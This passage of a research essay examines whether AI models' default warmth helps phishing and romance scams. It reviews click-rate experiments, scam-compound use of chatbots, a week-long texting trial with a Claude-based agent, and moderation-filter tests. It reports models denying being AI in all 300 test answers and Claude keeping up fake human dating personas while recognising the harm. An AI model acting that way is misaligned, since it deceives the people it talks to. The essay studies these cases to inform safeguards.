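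Studies of the emails themselves have focused on a few appeals, including authority (the email seems to come from someone the reader ought to obey) and scarcity (it says that time or places are running out). Authority has had inconsistent effects, raising clicks in one field experiment that Hydari and colleagues list and lowering compliance in another. In research that Chen and colleagues review, people recognised scarcity-based phishing more easily, and adding authority made phishing harder to recognise.

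Liking is the appeal closest to warmth, but there is much less evidence about whether it produces clicks. Hydari and colleagues coded the university's 17 emails for authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to internal matters, but not for friendliness.

Of the listed studies, an experiment with 474 students on valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal and certainty comes closest to testing tone. But valence is different from warmth because it also depends on what the message is about. News of a prize is more pleasant than news of a fine, however kindly the sender words it.

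### Emails written by a model

Phishing emails written by AI models haven't consistently beaten those written by people, as we might expect them to if a model's warmth and courtesy gave phishing a large advantage. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two in a large educational organisation, using emails that seemed to come from inside it. The model's emails did about as well as the human ones, and better on one of the three topics.

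In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), people clicked on 19–28% of the control emails, 30–44% of the emails that GPT-4 wrote, and 69–79% of the emails that people designed using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant to its target. GPT-4 could write fluent, courteous emails, so fluency and courtesy were apparently not enough to match the V-Triad emails.

The gap had closed in a similar experiment published in February 2026 as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly from universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent each person one of four kinds of email at random.

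The control group got an ordinary spam email about a research workshop, which the researchers had toned down so that email providers would let it through. The second group got an email that human experts had written. It seemed to come from a respected researcher at a top university and offered a limited number of places on a research project. For the third group, an automated system searched the web for each person's work and interests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on the results. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but the researchers could correct them before sending.

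The published click rates and group sizes imply these counts:

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The last column shows the range of true click rates that would fit each result reasonably well. To compare two groups, we can put a margin of error on the difference between their rates:

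margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The automated emails' click rate was 42 percentage points higher than the control's, with a margin of error of 23 points, so they almost certainly did get more clicks. The automated emails and the experts' emails had nearly the same click rate, but the margin of error for that difference was 28 points. The AI could have been much better or much worse than the experts, and a study this small would probably have missed it. Heiding and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect only a large effect.

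Chen and colleagues cite industry reports that AI-enabled phishing reaches click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Those figures match the results of this experiment, which suggests they come from it. If so, they are based on only 14 and 3 clicks, respectively.

### Why personalisation may explain the gap

The control email offered a workshop that cost money, and it mentioned researchers and a university but nothing about the individual reader. The experts' email offered something that almost anyone in research might want. The AI's emails could mention a person's own projects, interests and collaborators. The emails therefore differed in how relevant they were, who seemed to be writing and what was on offer, in addition to any difference in tone.

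People's own explanations also suggest that relevance mattered. About 40% of those in each AI group said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. They trusted the presentation (text, spelling, grammar and layout) of the AI's and the experts' emails equally. However, the researchers sorted the answers into categories that didn't include friendliness, and they didn't check whether independent coders would sort them the same way. A reader who warmed to the sender may also not have noticed it or thought it worth mentioning.

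*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an earlier study in which using information from people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. If personal context has that large an effect, it could explain the whole gap between the control emails and the AI's, even if tone made no difference.

A mistake in the experiment shows how easily results from groups this small can be misleading. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered the whole last part of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the other 13. Heiding and colleagues point out that the result could easily be chance. If they had instead made those 11 emails friendlier and got the same numbers, warmth would have seemed to have a large effect.

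The experiment is also weak evidence about a model's default manner. The researchers gave Claude detailed instructions on writing style and told it to use established persuasion techniques, so any warmth in the emails was at least partly requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the tie with human experts may no longer hold.

Lower cost is a more obvious advantage. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research and write one of these emails by hand, while the automated system did it for about four cents. They had no good estimate of how many clicks lead to a loss, so they used figures from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. At the median of 2.35%, emails to 1,000 people with a 54% click rate would produce about 13 victims. This estimate assumes that phishing clicks lead to losses about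 as often as marketing clicks lead to sales, which may not be true.

### A test on older people

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. They worked with Reuters journalists, who had collected several dozen emails from five chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received one to three of these. Twelve people (11%) clicked, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 18%.

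Reuters also reports that 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails sent by clients of Proofpoint, a security company, fooled the employees who received them. That is a share of emails, whereas the 11% for the chatbots' emails is a share of people, most of whom had more than one chance to click. The volunteers received 268 emails in total, so the comparable figure for the chatbots' emails is 12/268, or 4.5%.

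Even that comparison means little, because the two groups and their emails were so different. Choosing the most convincing emails probably raised the click rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received their messages within a few days, which may have lowered it.

The results don't show which chatbot writes the most effective phishing either, and Reuters says the study was not designed to. Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks from 91 messages, while ChatGPT's drew none from 33. But the study used only nine emails from five chatbots, fewer than two each on average, so a chatbot could look harmless just because its email made a dull offer. No clicks from 33 messages is also consistent with a true click rate as high as 10%. Comparing a warm model with a plain one would raise the same problems.

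The study had no control group, so it can't show whether human-written or less friendly emails would have drawn fewer clicks. Asking the volunteers didn't settle the question either. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on an email about discounts for older people, told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount and couldn't explain why he had clicked.

### How friendly is machine-written phishing?

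In the research that Chen and colleagues review, phishing messages written by people relied mostly on appeals to authority and scarcity, while those written by models tended to combine more appeals. The models' messages also used more verbs and pronouns and fewer numbers, which may make them sound more like one person talking to another.

Chen and colleagues then used a language model to score six appeals, including liking, in public collections of machine-written phishing. Scripts for longer phone conversations had an average liking score of 1.00, compared with 0.41 for scripts with a single message. In the longer conversations, liking was high from the start, while reciprocity, such as offering to help with a problem, built up over several turns. The collections came from different models and instructions, so the type of conversation may not have caused these differences.

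Their comparison with harmless messages tells us more about a model's manners. They scored appeals in pairs, and measured how much each pair's median score rose between human-written and machine-written text. For liking paired with liking, the score rose by 0.699 in phishing messages and by 0.807 in harmless ones:

0.699 − 0.807 = −0.108

The negative result means harmless messages gained more than phishing. Models seem to write in a likeable way whatever the message is for, as we would expect if friendliness is a default that carries over into other people's text.

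Friendliness is also less useful as a warning sign when models write the messages. In human writing, phishing scored higher than harmless messages on every pair of appeals. In the models' writing, phishing scored significantly higher on only two pairs, and the differences were tiny. The human and machine texts came from different collections, so differences in subject matter could explain some of this. Liking also includes flattery as well as warmth, and the scores don't measure whether anyone clicked.

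### When friendliness puts people off

Readers don't always welcome a friendly tone. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 American workers, using different amounts of information about their jobs. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it, giving 1,436 ratings in all.

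| What the model knew | How convincing, out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More personal detail made the emails more convincing, though the effect was clearest at the highest level of detail. Participants only said what they would do, and they chose to open the link far more often than the university's employees clicked on theirs, even though they knew what they were looking at. The percentages are useful for comparing the emails with each other, but not for predicting real clicks.

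The researchers left the tone to the model and then asked people what made the emails more or less convincing. Of the comments about style, which included clarity and formatting as well as tone, 152 were positive and 174 were negative. One person liked an email because it was "naturally friendly", and another distrusted one for being "a bit too friendly". A casual email convinced someone whose office was casual. Another worker thought a message with stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" was "more than likely a scam".

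That phrase closely resembles the opening of the polished version of the landlord's letter. If readers come to associate such phrases with fraud or with AI, a model's default courtesy could make a deceptive email less effective. But the workers had reason to be suspicious from the start, and someone who isn't expecting fraud may not notice the phrase.

Details about a person's work drew a more favourable response, with 220 positive comments and 109 negative. Many of the negative comments were about incorrect details, such as an email that mentioned lesson plans to someone who didn't write any. People seem to judge tone similarly, by whether it suits the supposed sender and the workplace. A model that makes every email equally warm will sometimes get the tone wrong.

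Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also asked people to judge machine-written emails, and these drew less suspicion than real phishing emails from an industry database. But the models had based their emails on individual people's Instagram posts, while the real emails were much less personal. As in the study with 101 volunteers, personalisation could explain the result.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied warmth alone. Francia and colleagues say that they did not control politeness, and the others changed the story, the sender or the amount of personal detail along with the tone. No study compared a model's default manner with a plainer one.

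A clean test of tone would be fairly simple to design. An employer that already runs simulated phishing campaigns could send its staff an email, such as one about renewing parking permits. A random half would get a plain version. The other half would get the same sender, facts, deadline and link, plus a friendly greeting, some concern for the reader and thanks at the end.

The warm version would be longer, so the plain one would need neutral padding. Other people should check beforehand that the two versions differ in warmth and not in how clear or urgent they seem. The subject lines should match, so that any difference in results comes from the body of the email. Researchers could vary the subject lines in a separate test to find out whether warmth gets more people to open a message. They would also need several pairs of emails on different topics, because a single pair might contain an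 odd phrase that puts people off.

Researchers should test politeness separately from warmth. They could do this with four versions of an email (plain, warm, polite, and both) without recruiting more people, since each comparison would still use everyone in the experiment. They should record passwords entered and emails reported as well as clicks, because a warm email might get no more clicks but still benefit a fraudster if fewer people report it.

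The main requirement is a large number of recipients. Suppose 11% of people click on the plain version and we want to detect a rise to 15%. By the usual standards, a real rise of that size should have an 80% chance of showing up (the power of the test), and a difference should have only a 5% chance of appearing when there is no real effect. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

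where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With p₁ = 0.11 and p₂ = 0.15, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0979 + 0.1275) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,100

With only 26 people per group, as in the largest groups in the 2026 experiment, the click rate would have to rise from 11% to about 43%. Smaller effects need far more people, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| Rise in click rate | People needed per group |
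|---|---|
| 11% to 15% | 1,100 |
| 11% to 13% | 4,100 |
| 11% to 12% | 16,000 |

Researchers can find 2,200 recipients without serious difficulty. The university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analysed reached an average of about 11,300 people each, and Francia and colleagues describe a field experiment that sent machine-written spear phishing to around 7,700. Either was large enough to detect a rise from 11% to 15%, and the university campaigns were large enough to detect a rise from 11% to 13%.

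Testing a developer's choice of persona would be harder. Researchers would give the same drafts to a warm model and a plain one, perhaps retrained in the way that Ibrahim and colleagues described, and send out the rewritten emails. The two sets would probably differ less than versions that someone had written to contrast. Even a rise of one percentage point in the click rate would give a fraudster who sends a million emails 10,000 more clicks, but researchers would need about 32,000 recipients to detect it.

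## Have fraudsters used model warmth, and does it win trust?

Romance-baiting depends on long, friendly conversations, so a model's warmth has much more chance to help there than in a phishing email. Workers in scam compounds ask AI assistants for warmer messages, and in one experiment people trusted a friendly model more than a human partner. Neither finding shows that the model's default manner increases people's trust.

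### Inside the scam compounds

Much romance-baiting comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked people to write to strangers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, draws on interviews with 145 insiders from these operations. Of these, 115 had done low-level scam work, mostly as trafficking victims. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

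Workers contact large numbers of people, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number, and then build trust with anyone who seems lonely and well off. A senior specialist takes over the account to propose the fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. Other divisions may split the work differently, but 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers.

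Most of what these workers write is innocuous friendly or romantic conversation, according to WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026). That made the researchers suspect that a language model could do it as well as a person.

Fraudsters could sound warm long before they had language models. One survivor received scripts to copy and paste, along with training in how to give victims "emotional value". One scammers' manual expresses concern as small orders, such as telling the victim to put down the phone and eat, so that the victim gets used to obeying. After another victim had refused for a long time to invest, the scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort and suggested a smaller step. A model could write such messages, but so could a trained person, which limits how much a model's warmth adds.

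From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers routinely used it to translate, to draft replies based on the chat so far, and to rewrite rough drafts in a style such as that of an "upper-class professional". In a minority of operations, managers handed out saved prompts that had worked well, including one that asked for a warm and affectionate translation. A worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because "you can ask it to use different emotional tones".

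None of the 34 insiders worked without ChatGPT, but even a random sample of that size might have missed such people if they made up as many as 8% of all insiders. The sample wasn't random, since the researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. But other accounts agree with theirs. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a man who had escaped forced labour at KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, described a room of hundreds of workers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans about bogus cryptocurrency investments.

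Fraudsters apparently had reasons besides warmth for choosing ChatGPT. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. The insiders also knew of no operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

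### What AI companies have caught

Companies that run AI models can see some of this activity in their own records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot whose operators marketed it for romance scams. They offered several AI models through the bot and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning emotionally intelligent. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, and the operators aimed it at victims in the United States, Japan and Korea.

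Whoever wrote that advertisement thought Claude's manner would attract customers. It's the most direct evidence that a model's reputation for warmth has some value to fraudsters, but it doesn't show that Claude's messages worked better than another model's, or that customers would have left if Claude had been plainer. Anthropic warned that the bot let people write persuasive, emotionally intelligent messages in a language they didn't speak well, without the usual mistakes, though a fluent but less warm model would also have removed the mistakes.

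Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that had automated friendly conversation by April 2026. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The average was up to 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day.

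The studio mixed real people into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. These workers handled video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps seem authentic. A weaker AI model suggested three replies at a time for them to choose from. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more.

The apps made money from the conversations themselves rather than from a fake investment, so this wasn't romance-baiting as defined earlier. A persona that people enjoyed talking to would have brought in money directly. But we can't tell how much Claude's usual manner contributed, because the studio's instructions, like those for an ordinary companion or role-playing app, gave Claude a character to play and a sequence of conversational stages to follow.

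OpenAI has found fraudsters asking for many different tones. The scammers described in its report *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) mostly used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and their targets' languages, but sometimes asked it to reply as a flirty young woman. They often approached men over 40, many of them in medicine, by commenting on the men's posts about golf. A network described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and asked for replies in a lawyer's style. Another, described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), ran fake romances and also posed as police officers who told people to pay fines for serious crimes.

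A scammer posing as a police officer has little use for a warm model. These networks all needed fluent text in whatever voice suited the story, which depends more on a model's ability than on its default tone.

The same OpenAI report describes a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. Social media advertisements sent them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers then took over with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI estimated, largely from what the scammers had typed, that the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

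### Did the AI help the fraudsters make money?

None of these cases shows how much the scammers would have made without AI. According to AP (2026), which investigated compounds in Myanmar with the television programme *FRONTLINE*, developers used ChatGPT and Gemini to build software that lets scammers work in dozens of languages. Scammers who bought it took in tens of millions of dollars, but that is their total income, some of which they would have made without AI.

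AI-written messages also often fail. In the 2025 romance-baiting case, OpenAI found social media posts that nobody responded to and conversations that ended with the target calling out the scam or asking to be left alone. Other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars.

OpenAI suggests that how scammers reach people matters a great deal, however much they use AI. Much of the response to the fake dating agency seems to have come from its paid advertisements. In a political influence campaign that OpenAI studied, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, probably because some accounts were much more popular than others. These cases don't isolate the effect of tone either, but they suggest that a friendly message achieves little if it reaches the wrong people.

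The people who receive these messages can use AI too. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

These companies can report only the misuse they detect. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable or new, not for being typical. A scammer who pastes in one curt message a day and sends the kinder version would be harder to detect and less likely to be chosen for a report.

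### Requested warmth and default warmth

In most of these cases where the tone is known, the scammers asked the model for it, so a plainer default tone would probably have changed little. A warm default could still help fraudsters in two ways.

Warmth can influence which model fraudsters choose, as the Telegram advertisement suggests. If only one developer made its model plainer, fraudsters who cared about warmth could switch to another.

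The model's warmth could also reach victims through translation. A worker who speaks no English can't tell whether ChatGPT's English is friendlier than the Chinese it came from. If the model adds warmth of its own, the victim will receive it even though the worker neither asked for it nor noticed it. Translation is one of the most common uses in both the interviews and OpenAI's reports, so even a small effect could matter. Researchers could measure it by comparing workers' original messages with the translations, but none of these reports does.

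A model's default manner can also hinder a fraudster. OpenAI found Cambodian scammers telling ChatGPT to remove em dashes, which many people associate with AI writing. The scammers may have wanted ChatGPT's fluency without readers recognising that AI had written the text.

### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win trust over a longer period. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, and told each one to text two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days, as part of a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a person, and the other was a software agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to write its messages.

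Both partners followed a week-long plan that drew on scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, standing in for the fake investment platform. Participants then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner, and the researchers told them that one had been an AI.

Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished. On average, they trusted the model more than the human partner, and 46% installed an app when the model suggested it, compared with 18% when the human did. They also sent 70–80% of their messages to the model rather than the human.

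People described the model much as we'd expect if its warmth had worked. One called it "a very good listener" that "made me feel heard and understood". Another found it such pleasant company that talking to it was "almost addictive".

Too much warmth can evidently make people suspect that they are talking to a model. A third participant had briefly suspected the truth "because of how nice and caring his answers are". This participant asked whether he was using AI to reply, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

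These remarks are weak evidence for comparing the AI and human partners, because the survey's open questions covered what people had liked most and least about the AI but not about the human. People also answered them after learning which partner was the AI.

### What the trust scores measured

The questionnaires covered four kinds of trust or connection. Every participant rated both partners, so the researchers could subtract one score from the other for each person and test whether the average difference was above zero.

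| Measure | What most of the questions asked | Average advantage for the model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Would this partner want to listen? | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Did the chats make you feel better or less lonely? | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Would this partner keep a promise? | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Did you feel able to trust them and share personal details? | 0.39 | 0.085 |
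| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if people really trusted both partners equally. The third column is in standard deviations of the individual differences. The paper labels these numbers r, which usually means a correlation, but they fit the p-values only as standardised differences. For the overall score,

t = 0.637 × √22 ≈ 2.99

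which gives p = 0.007 for 22 people.

A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.1, so the model's true advantage could be slight or very large.

The model did best on the measures closest to warmth. Two of the three emotional-trust questions are about whether the partner would want to listen. The researchers had told the model to be attentive and interested, so a high score mainly shows that people noticed. A romance-baiter also needs the victim to believe a promise about money. The questions about reliability are closer to this, and the model's lead on them was smaller and could be due to chance. But with so few participants, the gap between 0.70 and 0.40 could also be due to chance.

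### Ten installs against four

The percentages imply that 10 of the 22 people installed the model's app and 4 installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but whether it is significant depends on how many people installed both apps.

Someone who installed both apps, or neither, tells us nothing about which partner was more persuasive. Only people who installed exactly one app do. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have picked one as the other, like a fair coin. Suppose that b people installed only the model's app and c installed only the human's, with c the smaller number. The exact version of the usual test, known as McNemar's test, doubles the chance of getting c or fewer heads in b + c tosses:

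p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. If three people installed both apps, seven installed only the model's and one installed only the human's. The p-value is then 2 × (1 + 8) / 256 = 0.07.

| Installed both apps | Only the model's | Only the human's | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
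| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who obeyed the human also obeyed the model. That's possible, since some people will install almost any app when asked politely. If the two decisions were unrelated, we'd expect about two people to install both apps, which gives a p-value of 0.11. The installs therefore suggest that the model was more persuasive than the human, but the difference could be due to chance.

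The ten people who dropped out add to the uncertainty. They left because they lacked time or interest, and a romance-baiter would also lose people who lost interest in texting a stranger. If we count all 32 people and assume no dropout would have installed anything, the rates fall to 31% for the model and 13% for the human.

Installing the app was also a much smaller risk than investing money. Participants knew their partners belonged to a university study, the model mentioned the end of the study when it asked them to install the app, and the app was available from the official app stores. Gressel and colleagues say their figures don't predict how many people would lose money. They also point out that real targets may be easier to deceive than university volunteers, who probably know more about technology.

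### How else the partners differed

The model and the human partners differed in many ways besides warmth. The human partners came from the university, did the texting as part of their regular work and had six hours of training. Real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners probably did worse than experienced scammers would. The experiment shows only that a model can outdo beginners, but that still matters to a criminal group that constantly trains new workers.

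The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons. The human suggested a puzzle app and the model a productivity app. The model's persona had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app, so installing it was a small favour to someone the participant had been chatting to all week. Some people may also have had more use for a productivity app than a puzzle app. If the partners had swapped apps for half the participants, the researchers could have separated the effect of the app from the effect of the partner.

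Persistence may explain part of the model's advantage. The software detected when a conversation had gone quiet and determined whether to restart it. The researchers had arranged for the human partners to be consistently available too, but those partners may still have been slower to revive a quiet chat. Participants sent the model most of their messages, perhaps because it was charming or perhaps because it kept writing to them. More conversation could have built more trust whatever the tone.

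The model's instructions requested most of its warmth. They described one persona as warm and witty and the other as emotionally attuned, and they told both to take a deep interest in the participant's life. The human partners had the same instructions and similar personas, but a tired person may follow the instruction to take an interest less faithfully than a model does.

The researchers also had to remove much of the model's default manner, because its long, perfectly punctuated, instant replies would have given it away. They asked for short, informal messages, and the software then added pauses and small mistakes. Like the scammers who removed em dashes, they had to reduce the usual AI polish to deceive people. The experiment therefore tested a model's ability to imitate a warm person with considerable help, rather than the manner its developer gave it.

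When told that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because participants reinterpreted oddities they had previously excused. But it's also easier to pick the more machine-like of two partners than to suspect either one unprompted, and most victims of a real scam won't be told that an AI is involved.

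### The comparison that would isolate warmth

A comparison between a warm model and a person combines two effects:

(warm model − person) = (warm model − plain model) + (plain model − person)

The first term on the right is the effect of warmth. The second includes everything else, such as persistence, fluency and a good memory for what the other person said. The experiment measured only their sum, which for the installs was about 27 percentage points. Warmth might account for 25 of those points or just as easily for 2, and a plainer model might even have done better.

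To separate them, researchers would need two versions of the same model, one warm and one plain. They would need to keep everything else the same, including the app, the reason for installing it, the timing and length of messages, and the rules for restarting a conversation. They could make the models with the method Ibrahim and colleagues used to retrain GPT-4o in both directions.

Each version should also run with and without an instruction to be warm, because a developer controls the default but not what a fraudster asks for. That gives four groups:

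| | Instruction asks for warmth | Instruction leaves the tone open |
|---|---|---|
| Warm model | A | B |
| Plain model | C | D |

If each letter stands for the share of people who comply, and s is the share of fraudsters who ask for warmth, then the marginal effect of a warm default is

s × (A − C) + (1 − s) × (B − D)

As an invented example, suppose that the warm model gets 46% compliance when asked to be warm and 40% otherwise, while the plain model gets 44% and 30%. If 80% of fraudsters ask for warmth, the warm default raises compliance by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percentage points. If only 20% ask, it raises compliance by 8.4 points. The recorded cases suggest that many romance-baiters ask for warmth, but they don't show what share of fraudsters do.

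Researchers would need about 375 people in each group, or 1,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 46% and 36%. That's a lot of people to deceive for a week, even about something harmless, but software could hold all the conversations.

In the scam compounds, a person usually chooses what to send and a model improves it, so a second experiment could give human partners either a warm or a plain assistant for translating and polishing their messages. The researchers should also drop the rule that participants chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Real victims can stop replying whenever they like, and a week of forced conversation can't show whether warmth keeps them replying.

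## Why do refusals and filters miss courteous deception?

To stop fraudsters from using their models, AI companies mainly train the models to refuse harmful requests and run filters, which are separate programs that check text for signs of harm. Both work best when the harm is visible in the text. Almost anyone would suspect fraud in a threatening message from a supposed tax inspector who wants gift cards, but nobody can tell from a considerate letter about a flat whether the flat exists.

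A model that polishes a rental letter has no information about who the sender is, whether they have the keys, or what they will do with the deposit. In romance-baiting, some of the relevant events haven't happened yet. A kind question like "Did you sleep well?" could come from a friend or from someone who plans to recommend a fake investment six weeks later. A filter that reads only those words has to treat both senders alike.

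### Three filters and 1,000 conversations

Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to developers who build on AI models. Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts text into categories of harm, including non-violent crimes. OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective mainly detect toxic or otherwise harmful speech.

The researchers could not ethically send real romance-baiting conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations of each of four types. The romance-baiting conversations lasted seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and covered first contact and trust-building. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to include tactics from a scammers' manual, such as flattery, orders disguised as concern, hints of wealth and talk of a shared future. Three experts on these scams checked a random 40% of the conversations. If a filter flagged any message, the researchers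 counted the whole conversation as flagged.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag in the romance-baiting row was a mistake, triggered by something harmless. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. No filter correctly flagged any of the 250 romance-baiting conversations, so a true detection rate much above 1% is unlikely, at least for conversations like these.

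Courtesy doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI's and Google's tools also missed every tax scam, even though those scams were urgent and threatening, because neither tool is designed to detect fraud. Llama Guard did catch nearly all the tax scams and three-quarters of the overpayment scams, in which a buyer pretends to have paid too much and presses the seller to return the difference. It could have missed the romance-baiting conversations because they were friendlier or because they stopped before the investment stage. To find out which, researchers could test it on a tax scam worded as kindly as the landlord's letter, and on a romance-baiting conversation that continues until the investment comes up.

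The result also doesn't rule out a filter that could catch these conversations. The experts recognised deceptive tactics in them, though they knew what they were reading, and the three filters did not check for those tactics. Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, so newer filters may do better.

Long conversations create another problem for filters that check one message at a time. If a filter wrongly flags each message with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of n messages is

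1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The romance-baiting conversations had about 280 turns, so OpenAI's tool could have flagged 18.8% of them by misjudging about one message in 1,300. A filter that almost never misjudges a single message can therefore still misjudge a large share of long friendships. OpenAI's tool flagged far fewer of the ordinary chats, but those may have been shorter or less flirtatious.

### Asking a model whether it is human

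Gressel and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 would admit to being AI. The models' instructions, taken from the researchers' week-long texting experiment, described a human character and told the model not to reveal that it was an AI. The researchers asked each model five questions, 20 times each. The questions ranged from "Are you a bot?" to a protest from someone uncomfortable with an AI posing as a human. No model admitted to being AI in any of the 300 answers.

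All 300 answers came from one set of instructions, so the test shows how firmly the models kept to this role. It doesn't show how they would respond to every operator, or what they would have done without an order to pose as human. The models are also old. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though developers could still use it.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. In the dating-app network, where the deceit was "not visible from inside any exchange", the studio told Claude never to disclose that it was automated. Anthropic found that Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges it sampled. In a few of them, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but carried on. These observations cover one operator's customers, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had asked outright whether they were talking to a machine.

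Gressel and colleagues reported their results to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, and they want stronger disclosure requirements. A developer could require a model to admit to being an AI whenever someone asks, and accept that this will spoil some role-play, where someone might ask a character whether it is human as part of the story. The dating apps' instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, so Claude couldn't easily tell whether a question was sincere or part of a role-play.

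Even that rule would do little to protect most victims of the scam compounds, where a worker usually stands between the model and the victim. If the victim asks, "Are you using AI?", the question goes to the worker, who can just say no.

### What developers tell their models to do

Several rules in the October 2025 *Model Spec* apply to the fake landlord's letter.

OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse once a user has shown that they intend to break the law. If the intention is unclear, the assistant should usually assume the best and help, and it should never question users about their intentions just to decide whether to refuse. The assistant should therefore write a letter about a flat that doesn't exist unless the user reveals that it doesn't.

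The rule against misleading third parties is a default that an explicit instruction can override. In OpenAI's example, a company tells its chatbot to call itself Fred and deflect questions about which model it runs on, and OpenAI says the chatbot should comply. OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies, which also ban scamming. But it enforces the scamming ban mainly through measures outside the model, such as monitoring, because scamming concerns "how content is used after it is generated".

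OpenAI also lets the assistant translate, paraphrase or correct restricted material that a user supplies, provided that it adds nothing forbidden. OpenAI considers the added risk minimal because the user already has the material and could change it with other tools. A fraudster's rent letter isn't restricted, so it needs no such exception. The argument about risk is also weaker when the model makes the letter more courteous. The fraudster already has a draft, but the model adds concern for the reader that the draft lacked, and no policy forbids adding it.

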